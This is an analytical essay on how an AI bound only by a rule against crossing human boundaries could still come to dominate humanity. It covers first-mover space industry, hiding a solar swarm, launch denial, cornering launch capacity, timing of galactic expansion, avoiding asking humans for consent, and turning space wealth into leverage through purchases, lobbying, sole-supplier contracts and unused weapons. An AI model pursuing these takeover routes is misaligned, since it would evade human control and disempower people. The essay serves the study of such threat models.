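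A latecomer that invests the same amount as the leader and grows at the same rate stays behind by the same factor until the leader runs out of sunlight or material. Nearly all the sunlight then belongs to whoever started first, and this is the winner-takes-all effect that Davidson was unsure about. How strong it is depends on the doubling time *T*. With a head start of *h* years, the leader's final share is

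1 / (1 + 2^(−*h*/*T*)).

With a four-year head start, the leader gets about 99% of the resources if the industry doubles every seven and a half months, 80% if it doubles every two years, and only 57% if it doubles every ten years. A slow-growing factory may still use up the solar system eventually, but it is unlikely to be the only one doing so.

The latecomer might also grow faster, perhaps because it has learned from the leader's mistakes. If it starts *h* years late and its growth rate is higher by a fraction *x*, it catches up *h*/*x* years after it starts. A rival that starts four years late catches up in 20 years if it grows 20% faster, and in four years if it grows twice as fast. Either is soon enough to matter in a race that lasts 35 years.

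The chief objection to JordanStone's model was that rivals with the same technology would not wait. Anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could presumably also build it on Earth, and would already be expanding as fast as possible. Sitting out a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. This objection seems right when several actors get the technology at about the same time, because a year's delay would be decisive and so they would avoid it.

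JordanStone answered that a weaker actor might still get ahead by putting its effort into space while stronger ones concentrated on Earth. It might already own mines and factories there, or make an investment that others thought absurd. It might also hide its work. Collectors a millimetre thick are nearly invisible edge-on, the Sun's glare hides asteroids on its far side, and a growing swarm could pass for the power supply of an ordinary mine. But JordanStone is only about 20% confident that anyone could hide a swarm this way, and doubts that it would work for long. Another reader thought secrecy hopeless, because the necessary machines don't exist yet and developing them would take a research programme larger than Apollo. That objection is weaker for an AI that does its own research, though the AI would still have to buy hardware and launch it in full view.

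Davidson himself replied that Earth has room for so much growth that one actor might already have a decisive lead before going to space. Space would then add little to the contest between countries, though it would still make the winner's lead permanent.

### Building closer to the Sun

Once several actors have swarms, one can take a rival's sunlight by building collectors closer to the Sun, where they shade whatever is behind them. The rival can respond by building closer still. JordanStone expects this to continue until the collectors melt or cooling them costs too much, which favours whoever has the best design.

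A latecomer could overcome the first mover's lead by collecting sunlight closer to the Sun. The area of a sphere depends on the square of its radius, so surrounding the Sun at a tenth of Mercury's distance takes only a hundredth of the area. With a hundredth of the collecting area, a latecomer could therefore intercept all the light headed for a complete swarm at Mercury's distance, which would more than cancel an 80-fold lead. Heat makes this hard. A dark sheet that radiates from both sides would settle at about 530 kelvin at Mercury's distance and nearly 1,700 kelvin at a tenth of it, not far below the melting point of iron. Ordinary solar cells would fail at much lower temperatures. The first mover could also occupy the inner orbits itself, since it has more material to spare.

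It is unclear whether the boundary rule allows an AI to shade collectors that people own. The AI would not touch the collectors, and nobody owns the sunlight before it arrives. Courts have disagreed about similar cases. In 1959 a Florida court let the Fontainebleau Hotel in Miami Beach build a 14-storey tower that shaded the swimming pool of the hotel next door, holding that the neighbour had no legal right to the sunlight. English law, by contrast, can protect a window that has had uninterrupted light for 20 years. If the rule followed the Florida court, an AI could block sunlight from every human collector around the Sun without crossing a boundary, as long as it did not block Earth's sunlight.

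### Closing the way out of Earth

A first mover might also try to stop anyone else from leaving Earth. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse examines a plan in which someone sends self-sufficient machines into space and then fills the orbits around Earth with debris, which later rockets would have to fly through.

A rocket crosses the busiest orbits in about eight minutes, so at present debris should destroy only about one launch in two million. On very pessimistic assumptions, about 78% of launches would get through even after a runaway chain of accidental collisions. Deliberate debris could be much worse, because the attacker can choose the size of the fragments. If a rocket hits *C* fragments on average and any hit destroys it, its chance of getting through is e^(−*C*). With an average of ten hits, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance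 of getting one through.

Moorhouse's formula implies that this requires about 58,000 tonnes of millimetre-wide fragments, nearly four times the mass of everything people now have in orbit. (The article gives a tenth of that tonnage because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes.) Launching the fragments would take almost 400 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket and cost about $170 billion at $3,000 per kilogram. The debris also falls back to Earth over time, so the attacker would have to keep replacing it.

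Shielding helps the rockets more than extra debris helps the attacker. A thin outer sheet shatters a fragment, and a thicker wall behind it catches the pieces. If this stopped 99% of the dangerous hits, an average of ten per launch would fall to 0.1, and nine launches in ten would succeed. The inner wall would have to be about 0.66 centimetres thick, and rocket tanks are already about half a centimetre thick. Moorhouse thinks it more likely than not that the escaping rockets would win. In the discussion of a shorter version, *Could space debris block access to outer space*, one reader proposed a method that might work better, a dense grid of satellites armed with lasers or interceptors that could hit rockets as they left the atmosphere. The same reader noted that these satellites would have to spread out around the whole planet, while people on the ground could launch all their rockets from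 one place.

The United States may soon have the means to attempt something like this. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord*, the physicist Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. They also consider whether the United States could use planned space-based missile interceptors to keep rivals from following it into space. Rivals could jam or hack the interceptors, fire lasers at them from the ground or attack launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

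A boundary-respecting AI could not use most of these methods, because they destroy other people's property. It could do a good deal else.

| Exclusionary move | Does the rule allow it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mining the best asteroids first | Yes | Nobody owns them |
| Filling the most useful orbits with its own machines | Yes, if they endanger nobody's spacecraft | Nobody owns an orbit |
| Booking all the spare launch capacity for years | Yes | The launch companies agree |
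| Refusing to sell its technology | Yes | Nobody else has a claim to it |
| Shading a rival's collectors | Unclear | The collectors are untouched, but useless |
| Hacking a rival's computers | No | They belong to someone |
| Filling Earth's orbits with debris | No | It would wreck satellites and rockets |
| Shooting down rockets | No | They belong to someone, and may carry people |

The launch market looks especially easy to corner. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* introduces another conversation between Parrack and Davidson, about how the concentration of power would change if space became the cheapest place to expand computing and only SpaceX could launch enough. An AI that had already reserved the rockets could keep competitors from using them without attacking anything.

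Moorhouse doesn't think a first mover has to block anyone, because an actor that simply grew faster than the rest of the world could take the energy and resources beyond Earth by mostly non-coercive means. The boundary rule therefore prohibits the violent ways of staying ahead but allows the main one, which is faster growth.

### One AI, several AIs or a state's AI

A single AI with one set of goals would avoid some of the problems that Davidson raises for countries. The United States leaks technology because thousands of companies each want to make a sale, whereas one AI could turn down every sale that would help a rival catch up. The AI also has less reason to fear setting a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, so people who foresaw this might never form the bloc.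 An AI whose copies all want the same thing has no faction that would gain by breaking away.

An AI that respected human boundaries would start with very little of its own, and its rivals would not have to follow the same rule. It could not protect its monopoly by sabotaging a competing laboratory, even though that laboratory could sabotage it. It might also have trouble defending a distant mine from people trying to take it, since any weapon that stopped them could destroy their ship. It would have to rely on being far ahead and in a place people couldn't easily reach.

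If several AIs of similar ability start at about the same time, none is likely to outgrow the rest, but their goals would still affect the result. Suppose ten AIs begin with equal shares. If nine stop expanding once they have enough and the tenth keeps going, the tenth ends up with nearly everything. The AIs might also cooperate. One of Davidson's critics expected superintelligent systems to bargain as a group and leave people with little of the gains from trade, much as European powers took most of the profit from their colonies even while competing with each other.

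Rivalry between AIs doesn't protect people's share either. If ten AIs divide the solar system equally and none of them works for people, no AI dominates the others, but humanity has still lost the resources. Competition also discourages pausing while people decide what they want done with space, because anyone who pauses loses ground to the others. People would benefit from the rivalry only if some of the AIs were loyal to them and started early enough.

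An AI employed by a state is the closest match to Davidson's original analysis. The state can grant licences and land, spend far more than $500 million, and keep its companies from selling to rivals. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation from January 2026, considers why twice a rival's output could amount to 30 years of technological advantage. A state with such a lead wouldn't need its AI to break the boundary rule, because it could use other machines or soldiers to keep rivals out of space.

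As long as the state stayed in control, however, the resources would belong to some people rather than to an AI. That could still be terrible for everyone else. Davidson thinks Americans in general would dislike shutting other democracies out of trade to dominate them, but that a small group that had seized power might be much more willing to do it. The AI would gain the state's advantages if it, rather than the government, decided what to build.

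A rival shut out of the solar system could still try to reach other stars. JordanStone thinks it would probably fail, because whoever holds the Sun's energy can launch faster probes and interfere with the lasers that propel the rival's probes. Even the nearest star would probably take about a century to reach, and the most distant reachable places are constantly moving out of range.

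## How much of the universe can be reached and what delay costs

More than 95% of the galaxies astronomers can observe are already out of reach, because space is expanding too fast for even light leaving Earth today to get to them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that light leaving now could still reach. This region sets the outer limit of the cosmic endowment, and it shrinks every year. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would therefore seem to have a reason to leave at once, but the strength of that reason depends on how fast the region shrinks.

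### The furthest that light can go

In the standard model of cosmology, the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. A traveller between them would then be like an ant walking along a rubber band that doubles in length every minute, and the ant may never get past a certain mark. If the band stretched at a steady speed instead, the ant would reach the far end, although it might take an extremely long time.

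Let *a*(*t*) be the scale factor, which compares distances at time *t* with distances today, so that *a* is 1 now and 2 when distances have doubled. In a short time *dt*, light covers a distance *c dt*. On a map drawn at today's scale, that counts as only *c dt*/*a*(*t*), because the space it crosses has stretched. Adding up every step from now on gives

comoving distance = *c* ∫ *dt* / *a*(*t*), from now to infinity.

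"Comoving" distances are measured at today's scale. Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon. *The Expanding Universe* (Davis 2026) describes it as the distance light can travel between now and the end of the universe.

If the expansion were already purely exponential, with *a* = e^(*Ht*), the integral would be *c*/*H*. If distances double every 12 billion years, that is about 17.3 billion light-years. The actual distance is 16.5 billion light-years, because space is still expanding slightly faster than its eventual rate. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, so the affectable part is (16.5/46.4)³ of its volume, or about 4.5%.

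Ord estimates that this region contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. An AI might not be able to use all of it, because about 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread extremely thinly between the galaxies. Probes that went more than half the maximum distance could never report back, so an AI that wanted to hear from its probes would be limited to about 2 billion galaxies.

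### Three galaxies a year

At present the radius *r* of the affectable universe shrinks by one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about

3 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10,

or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second.

| Delay | Share of the reachable galaxies lost |
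|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | Everything outside the Local Group |

The Local Group is the Milky Way and its 54 nearest companions, which gravity holds together however much space expands.

Ord concludes that there is no real reason to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the probes faster by one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of a successful launch by the same amount.

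### A probe for every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out what it would take to reach other galaxies. They would launch probes from around the Sun directly at every reachable galaxy instead of hopping from one to the next, because a longer journey through nearly empty space takes more time but hardly any more energy. Fixed launchers, powered by a Dyson swarm, would accelerate the probes, so each probe would need a rocket only for braking. It would also carry a replicator that could copy itself on arrival and send the copies to the galaxy's other stars.

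The replicator would have a mass of 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this figure partly by analogy with acorns. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn can build a large, solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
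|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that half of this power ends up in the probes. Launching the small replicator at every galaxy therefore takes at most about six hours of the Sun's output. Launching the large one takes thousands of years, but even a delay of 11,400 years would put only about two millionths of the affectable universe out of reach.

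Armstrong and Sandberg's highest count is about a fifth of Ord's, partly because their probes cannot go as far as light. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (Heyl 2013) shows that the expansion of space slows a coasting object, whose momentum halves each time distances double. Over one doubling, a probe that starts at 50% of light speed slows to about 28%, while one that starts at 99% slows only to 96%. Armstrong and Sandberg also used older measurements of the expansion, which put the farthest distance light can reach closer to 15.5 billion light-years. The slower probes and older measurements together account for a factor of nearly two. Most of the rest comes from the density of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies, and Ord's figure for density is slightly more than twice theirs.

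If slow probes landed, refuelled and launched again often enough to keep their average speed near 50% of light speed, they could travel about twice as far as coasting probes and reach seven or eight times as many galaxies.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. The number of probes needed for one to get through is

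*R* = e^(*dAρ*),

where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains. For the furthest galaxies *R* is about 31, so they would send 40 to each. Ten times as much dust would raise *R* to the tenth power of 31, or hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg say that this would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group. By their own formula, though, the slower probes would need at most about a thousand per galaxy, so thick dust looks more likely to slow the expansion than to stop it.

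The braking rocket is just as sensitive. To stop 30 grams travelling at half the speed of light, a fission rocket needs a launch mass of about 31 tonnes. If its exhaust were 10% slower, it would need nearly five times as much. An AI might avoid the problem by braking against a galaxy's magnetic field. Armstrong and Sandberg leave out this option to keep their estimate conservative.

### If dark energy is fading

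All these distances assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. The ratio of its pressure to its energy density, called *w*, is exactly −1 if the density is constant. The affectable universe is finite only if *w* stays below −1/3. If dark energy fades enough, this limit disappears and a probe could eventually reach any galaxy.

It may be fading. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, measures a pattern in the spacing of galaxies whose true size is known. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) explains how comparing its apparent size at different distances reveals how fast space expanded in the past. Analysts often fit the results with

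*w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*),

where constant dark energy would give *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0. Cahill (2025), in *A DESI universe with time-dependent dark energy is 119 Myr younger*, quotes DESI's values as −0.752 and −0.86, after combining its data with supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) gives the significance of such results as 4.2 sigma, a discrepancy that chance would produce only about once in 40,000 tries.

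The evidence that dark energy changes has since weakened. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which combines 2,884 supernovae with the other data, gets −0.861 and −0.60, both closer to the values expected if dark energy is constant. The significance is 3.3 sigma, and a Bayesian comparison only weakly favours changing over constant dark energy. In *SPT-3G D1* (2026), two of the three main supernova samples give less than 3 sigma. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) finds less than 2 sigma if the early universe scattered more of the Big Bang's afterglow than cosmologists usually assume.

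But the question is still open. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, also don't fit the standard model neatly, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. In 2025, a team at Yonsei University made the stronger claim that the expansion is not accelerating at all, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects this.

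*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes three possible futures for dark energy. It might recover its strength, and could even tear everything apart in a "Big Rip". It might fade almost to nothing, and then matter would again control the expansion and the horizon would disappear. Or its density might become negative, and the universe would collapse. In the model that *The Lifespan of our Universe* favours, the collapse comes in about 20 billion years. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) finds a 93.8% preference for a change that could end in collapse, but only within one model. Schilling calls a collapse a remote possibility.

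A short delay would lose little in any of these futures. If dark energy fades away, waiting loses even less than Ord calculated. If the universe collapses in 20 billion years, a year's delay uses up one part in 20 billion of the time left. A Big Rip would be more than 100 billion years away if *w* were −1.1, roughly the lowest value that Ord thought the data allowed.

### If somebody else got there first

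Ord's 20 billion galaxies might already have other claimants. In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed a model of "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model tries to explain why humanity appeared so early. Many stars will last for trillions of years, so if life could arise around them at any time, most civilisations should appear much later than ours. If grabby aliens filled the universe first, those later civilisations would never arise, and our early appearance would be less surprising.

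Hanson and colleagues estimated that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that humanity could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Each would end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, so humanity's share would be hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the affectable universe.

We would also lose more by delaying if aliens were expanding towards us. Suppose they are approaching from every side as fast as we could expand, and we would meet them after *T* years if we left now. If we wait one year, we meet them half a year's travel closer to home and, ignoring the expansion of space, lose a fraction 3/(2*T*) of the volume we could have reached. With Hanson's range for *T*, the loss is between one part in 1.3 billion and one part in 130 million a year, or 4 to 40 times the loss to the horizon. A century's delay would still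 lose us less than one part in a million.

The evidence for grabby aliens is indirect. The puzzle of why we arrived so early mostly disappears if planets around small, long-lived stars are bad places for life. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had left two billion years ago. Nobody has seen such probes, which suggests that expanding civilisations are rare. This evidence is limited because, as Ord points out, we would see almost nothing of a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light until it arrived. Its probes would be right behind the light that revealed them.

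### Lives lost every second

Nick Bostrom made delay sound far more costly. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts the people who could live around stars that now shine on nothing. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars. Suppose each could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17. The supercluster could then run

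10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 a second. Even if people have to be biological, with ten billion of them around an average star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

These numbers are consistent with Ord's tiny percentages. If the supercluster's stars could support those minds for ten billion years, the total would be 10^46 lives, and a century's delay would lose one in a hundred million of them. Bostrom makes the same comparison and concludes that safety matters far more than speed. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

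Bostrom's argument therefore counts against letting an AI take the universe quickly. Waiting a century might give people time to discover that the AI's goals were badly wrong. If that raised the chance of a good outcome by even one in a million, the gain would be worth far more than the galaxies lost in the meantime.

Bostrom acknowledges that speed matters more to people who care mainly about those already alive, who may die before they see any benefit. This is a good reason to hurry with medicine, and perhaps with industry near the Sun, but a poor reason to hurry to other galaxies, because Andromeda, the nearest large one, is 2.5 million light-years away.

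### What might make an AI hurry

An AI might dislike delay because stars keep burning fuel it could use. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a year of uncollected sunlight wastes about one part in five billion of what remains, close to the yearly loss to the horizon. The smallest stars will last for trillions of years, so they waste their fuel much more slowly. Collecting starlight may not be the best way to use a star. According to Ord, stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. For an AI able to do that, letting a star like the Sun shine for six months would lose less than a trillionth of its mass.

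If the AI wanted to compute as much as possible, it might collect matter early and use it very late. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature. In 500 billion years the universe's background radiation will be about a trillion times colder, so the same energy could in principle erase a trillion times as many bits, though Ord warns that there may be no hardware that works at such temperatures.

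Impatience is a stronger reason to hurry, but only for resources nearby. Suppose an AI values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait. A star it could reach in a century would keep more than a third of its value, but Andromeda would be worth essentially nothing to it. Such an AI would rush to collect the Sun's light and ignore other galaxies. An AI that cared about galaxies billions of light-years away would have to be so patient that waiting a century would hardly matter to it.

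Rivals are the most serious reason to hurry, because they could take far more than an AI would lose to the expansion of the universe while it waited. But a head start matters less between galaxies than around the Sun. If one AI sends a probe to Andromeda at 99% of light speed, a rival's probe travelling at almost the full speed of light could leave about 25,000 years later and still arrive first. An AI with competitors might therefore do better to build faster launchers than to leave early. It would still want to secure the Sun quickly, because the launchers would need its power.

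Fear of rivals could also lead an AI to claim galaxies it had no use for. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation might fill the universe with "police probes" just to stop anyone else from using the universe's resources against it. An AI with satiable preferences could reason the same way.

### What waiting for human consent would cost

If an AI had to ask humanity before it left the solar system, and people took a century to answer, it would lose about 300 of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, or fewer than 20 in every billion. If grabby aliens were closing in at the fastest rate in Hanson's range, the loss would be about 750 in every billion. The watchman that Neyman proposed, which would keep space closed until people had decided how to divide it, could therefore wait a century with little loss.

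Neither the boundary rule nor the small size of the loss makes an AI wait, however. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent takes a region it is otherwise indifferent to if it gains anything by doing so, even one part in five billion. An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible and was bound only by the boundary rule would begin expanding as soon as its preparations allowed.

Designers could change this with very little loss to the AI. If it valued asking first at just over one part in 50 million of everything it could gain, it would rather wait a century than leave without an answer. This preference is much easier to achieve than one for leaving people's land alone, which has to outweigh every use the AI might ever find for the land.

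An AI that waited for people to decide would lose little from the delay, but they might then allow it only a tenth of the galaxies, or none. Accepting that would mean giving up nearly everything it wanted, so an AI that expected such an answer would have a strong reason not to ask. A pause also has to bind every rival that can launch a probe.

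## How wealth in space becomes power over people on Earth

An AI could own most of the solar system without having a say in who governs France. To rule anyone without violating any human boundary, it has to trade what it has in space for things that people on Earth control, or become so strong that people start adapting their plans to it.

Some resources from space would buy little on Earth. If the AI brought back a billion tonnes of platinum, the price would collapse. But it could sell electricity beamed from orbit, computing power, and designs for medicines and machines. Demand for cures, at least, is unlikely to run out soon.

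### A fixed income in an economy a million times larger

Picture a retired teacher whose pension always buys what $50,000 buys now. World output starts at $100 trillion a year and grows a millionfold, with nearly all the growth going to the AI. Bidders spend a constant share *s* of total output *Y* on seaside land. There are *N* plots, so each costs

*p* = *sY* / *N*.

The supply of seaside land is fixed, so its price *p* rises as fast as *Y*. The price of bread stays the same unless someone bids up the price of wheat fields.

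| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's income | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loaves it buys at $5 each | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Teacher's share of world output | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Price of a seaside plot | $100,000 | $100 billion |
| Years of income needed to buy it | 2 | 2 million |

A teacher would still eat as well as ever but couldn't outbid an AI made rich by resources in space for anything scarce, such as a television station, a good lawyer's time or the mineral rights under a village. The AI may not care about buying things on Earth, but if it spent just a millionth of its income here, it would spend about as much as everyone alive today combined.

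*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose control of society through many small advances in AI, without a sudden takeover. It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks even if they live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. The teacher's loss is only relative, but it could become absolute. Growing wheat takes land and baking bread takes energy, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could eventually outbid people for both.

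### Buying land and firms

Suppose the AI's company offers $50 million for a farm worth $500,000. Most farmers would sell, and so would most of their neighbours. The rule allows all these sales, as long as the company doesn't lie or threaten anyone.

The boundary rule also allows less comfortable bargains. The company might offer a farmer the only cure for a dying daughter in exchange for the farm. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) argues that an offer you can reject only adds to your options, but one you can't reject reduces your freedom just as a penalty would, however welcome it is. The boundary rule doesn't make this distinction, so it permits the trade as long as the farmer agrees.

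Firms are easier to buy than farms, because a few owners who refuse to sell can't block the purchase. In Britain, a bidder who wins 90% of the shares in a takeover offer can compel the remaining shareholders to sell. The boundary rule doesn't settle whether those shareholders accepted this risk when they bought shares in a company governed by British law, or whether the AI is taking their property without consent.

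People who own their land can refuse to sell, but tenants have no such protection. If the AI's company buys an apartment building and lets the leases run out, the tenants have to leave, even though the company hasn't violated any of their boundaries.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from taxes on people's incomes and payrolls. A government that depends on its citizens' work has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content, even when it doesn't much care about them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025.

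Suppose an AI that has grown rich in space offers to give the government twice its present revenue every year. Accepting would be popular, since the government could abolish income tax. But the government would then have more to fear from losing the AI's goodwill than its citizens'. Kulveit and colleagues compare states that live on AI revenue to rentier states, which live on oil or minerals and so have less reason to listen to their people. The comparison is imperfect, because Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its people still have to work.

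Governments also need people to enforce their orders. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that this check on governments disappears if machines replace soldiers and police. A boundary-respecting AI could not attack a crowd itself, but it could sell a government machines that would, unless its designers had ruled that knowingly equipping someone to cross a boundary counts as crossing it.

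In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critic accepts that people will stop earning wages but doubts that this would disempower humanity as a whole, because people will still own the capital. If AIs earn wages at all, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%. The critic therefore expects power to end up with a few rich people and officials, which is bad but different from everyone losing power. The critic guesses that, if developers have solved alignment, a future in which everyone loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

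The critic also asks why AIs would own capital. For an AI in space, the answer depends on the contracts it made before it left Earth. If its investors secured a lasting claim to whatever its machines produce, the critic is right that a small group of humans ends up with the power. If nobody secured those terms, the AI controls wealth that no human has a claim to. Taxing that wealth would be difficult, since a government can tax goods that arrive on its territory but has no practical way to collect tax on a mirror orbiting near Mercury.

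Duvenaud answers the point about ownership with a historical example. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who had once owned everything became figureheads. This happened without anyone seizing the aristocrats' estates, so the example fits an AI that respects human boundaries. Duvenaud admits to having no conclusive argument that people couldn't keep a small income from their property forever.

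Finally, the critic argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. This is persuasive about Earth, where governments can change a tax or break up a company. In space, the argument holds only until the factory no longer needs supplies from Earth. The early signs of trouble would also include benefits such as lower taxes and cheaper electricity. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People could interrupt that progress much more easily on Earth than in a factory they no longer supply.

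### Persuasion and lobbying

A newspaper that depends on its readers' money has to print things they want to read. An owner a million times richer than all the readers together can give the paper away and ignore what they want. A critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will keep control of culture because they will be the ones paying for it, but this assumes that the AI doesn't pay more.

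The AI could sway people without printing anything false, by funding some true stories, leaving others unreported, and hiring the best campaigners for every cause it favoured. The rule forbids deception and methods of persuasion that corrupt people's judgement, but it allows an AI to give people good arguments for one side only. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies Pettit's ideas to AI, quotes his remark that freedom requires that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door "or jam it, or conceal ...". The doors stand for people's options, and someone who owns most of the media can conceal many of them.

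Lobbying lets the AI get people to do what it may not do itself. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes, with compensation, for a private development that the city hoped would create jobs. An AI that wanted a valley whose owners wouldn't sell could promise the state far more jobs or money. The state would then take the valley and sell it to the AI's company. The AI would not have broken a rule that covers only what it does directly.

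Bribery is a similar problem because the official consents to the exchange. The public loses out without consenting, but it doesn't lose anyone's body, land or goods. Designers who want the AI to stay out of politics need to forbid bribery separately, and probably lobbying too.

### The only supplier

If the AI sells electricity for a tenth of what it costs to generate on Earth, power companies will close their plants. Twenty years later, few people will remember how to run one. The AI can then ask for almost anything when the contract comes up for renewal, because refusing would mean several years without enough electricity.

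Cutting off the supply in the middle of a contract would break a promise, and perhaps the rule, but declining to renew the contract would break neither. This is a version of the case from Lakin's compilation in which an AI takes over the economy and then stops working, except that here the AI only has to be able to stop.

Countries can protect themselves by keeping a second source of energy. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and cut off most of it the next year. Europe coped, at great expense, by buying liquefied gas from elsewhere and using less. Maintaining idle power stations as a backup would be cheap by comparison, but every country would be tempted to save the money, especially while the AI was behaving well.

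Supplying defence is harder to fit within the rule. Shooting down an invader's aircraft destroys property and may kill the crew, so unless the rule has an exception for defending others, the AI can offer only warnings, shelters and other passive protection. It could still sell weapons to willing buyers, and by choosing which governments to arm, it would decide the outcome of many wars.

### Weapons that are never used

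Launchers that send collectors into orbit around the Sun could also send rocks to Earth. At 1% of light speed, a thousand-tonne projectile carries about as much energy as a billion tonnes of TNT. The rule forbids the AI to launch one at Earth and, on any sensible reading, to threaten to, but it doesn't forbid owning the launcher.

If everyone were certain that the AI would never break the rule, the launcher would give it no leverage, because nobody gives way to an attack that can't happen. Doubt changes this. Suppose a country believes that offending the AI raises the chance of an attack by one in a thousand, and that an attack would destroy all its wealth, worth $100 trillion. It should then be willing to give up as much as

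(1 / 1,000) × $100 trillion = $100 billion

to avoid giving offence, even before counting the lives at stake. The AI hasn't asked for anything. It might honestly say that it will never attack, and the country would still be wise to think twice before taxing it.

### Interference and domination

The Roman republicans considered a slave with a kind master unfree, because the slave could do as he liked only while the master allowed it. Pettit builds a theory of freedom on this idea. Someone interferes with you when they remove one of your options, attach a penalty to it or mislead you about it. They dominate you if they can do these things at will, even if they never do.

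The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a colony whose rulers mostly leave it alone. It seems wrong to say that the colonists would become less free by winning independence, but that may follow if freedom means only the absence of interference, since their new government will probably pass more laws. Joseph Priestley made the point about the American colonies in 1769, writing that the power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

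The boundary rule forbids the AI from interfering with the choices it protects. For Pettit, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere "with little or no difficulty or danger". As the AI gets stronger, the difficulty and danger of interfering fall towards zero, even if it never interferes. The AI can therefore keep the rule perfectly and still dominate everyone on Earth. It doesn't need total power to do so, since domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of the concept notes.

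Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, draws the same conclusion about an AI that is kind as well as powerful. Citizens can accept a government's power because they can challenge its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. They could do neither to a superintelligence, so they would be its pets even if it treated them kindly.

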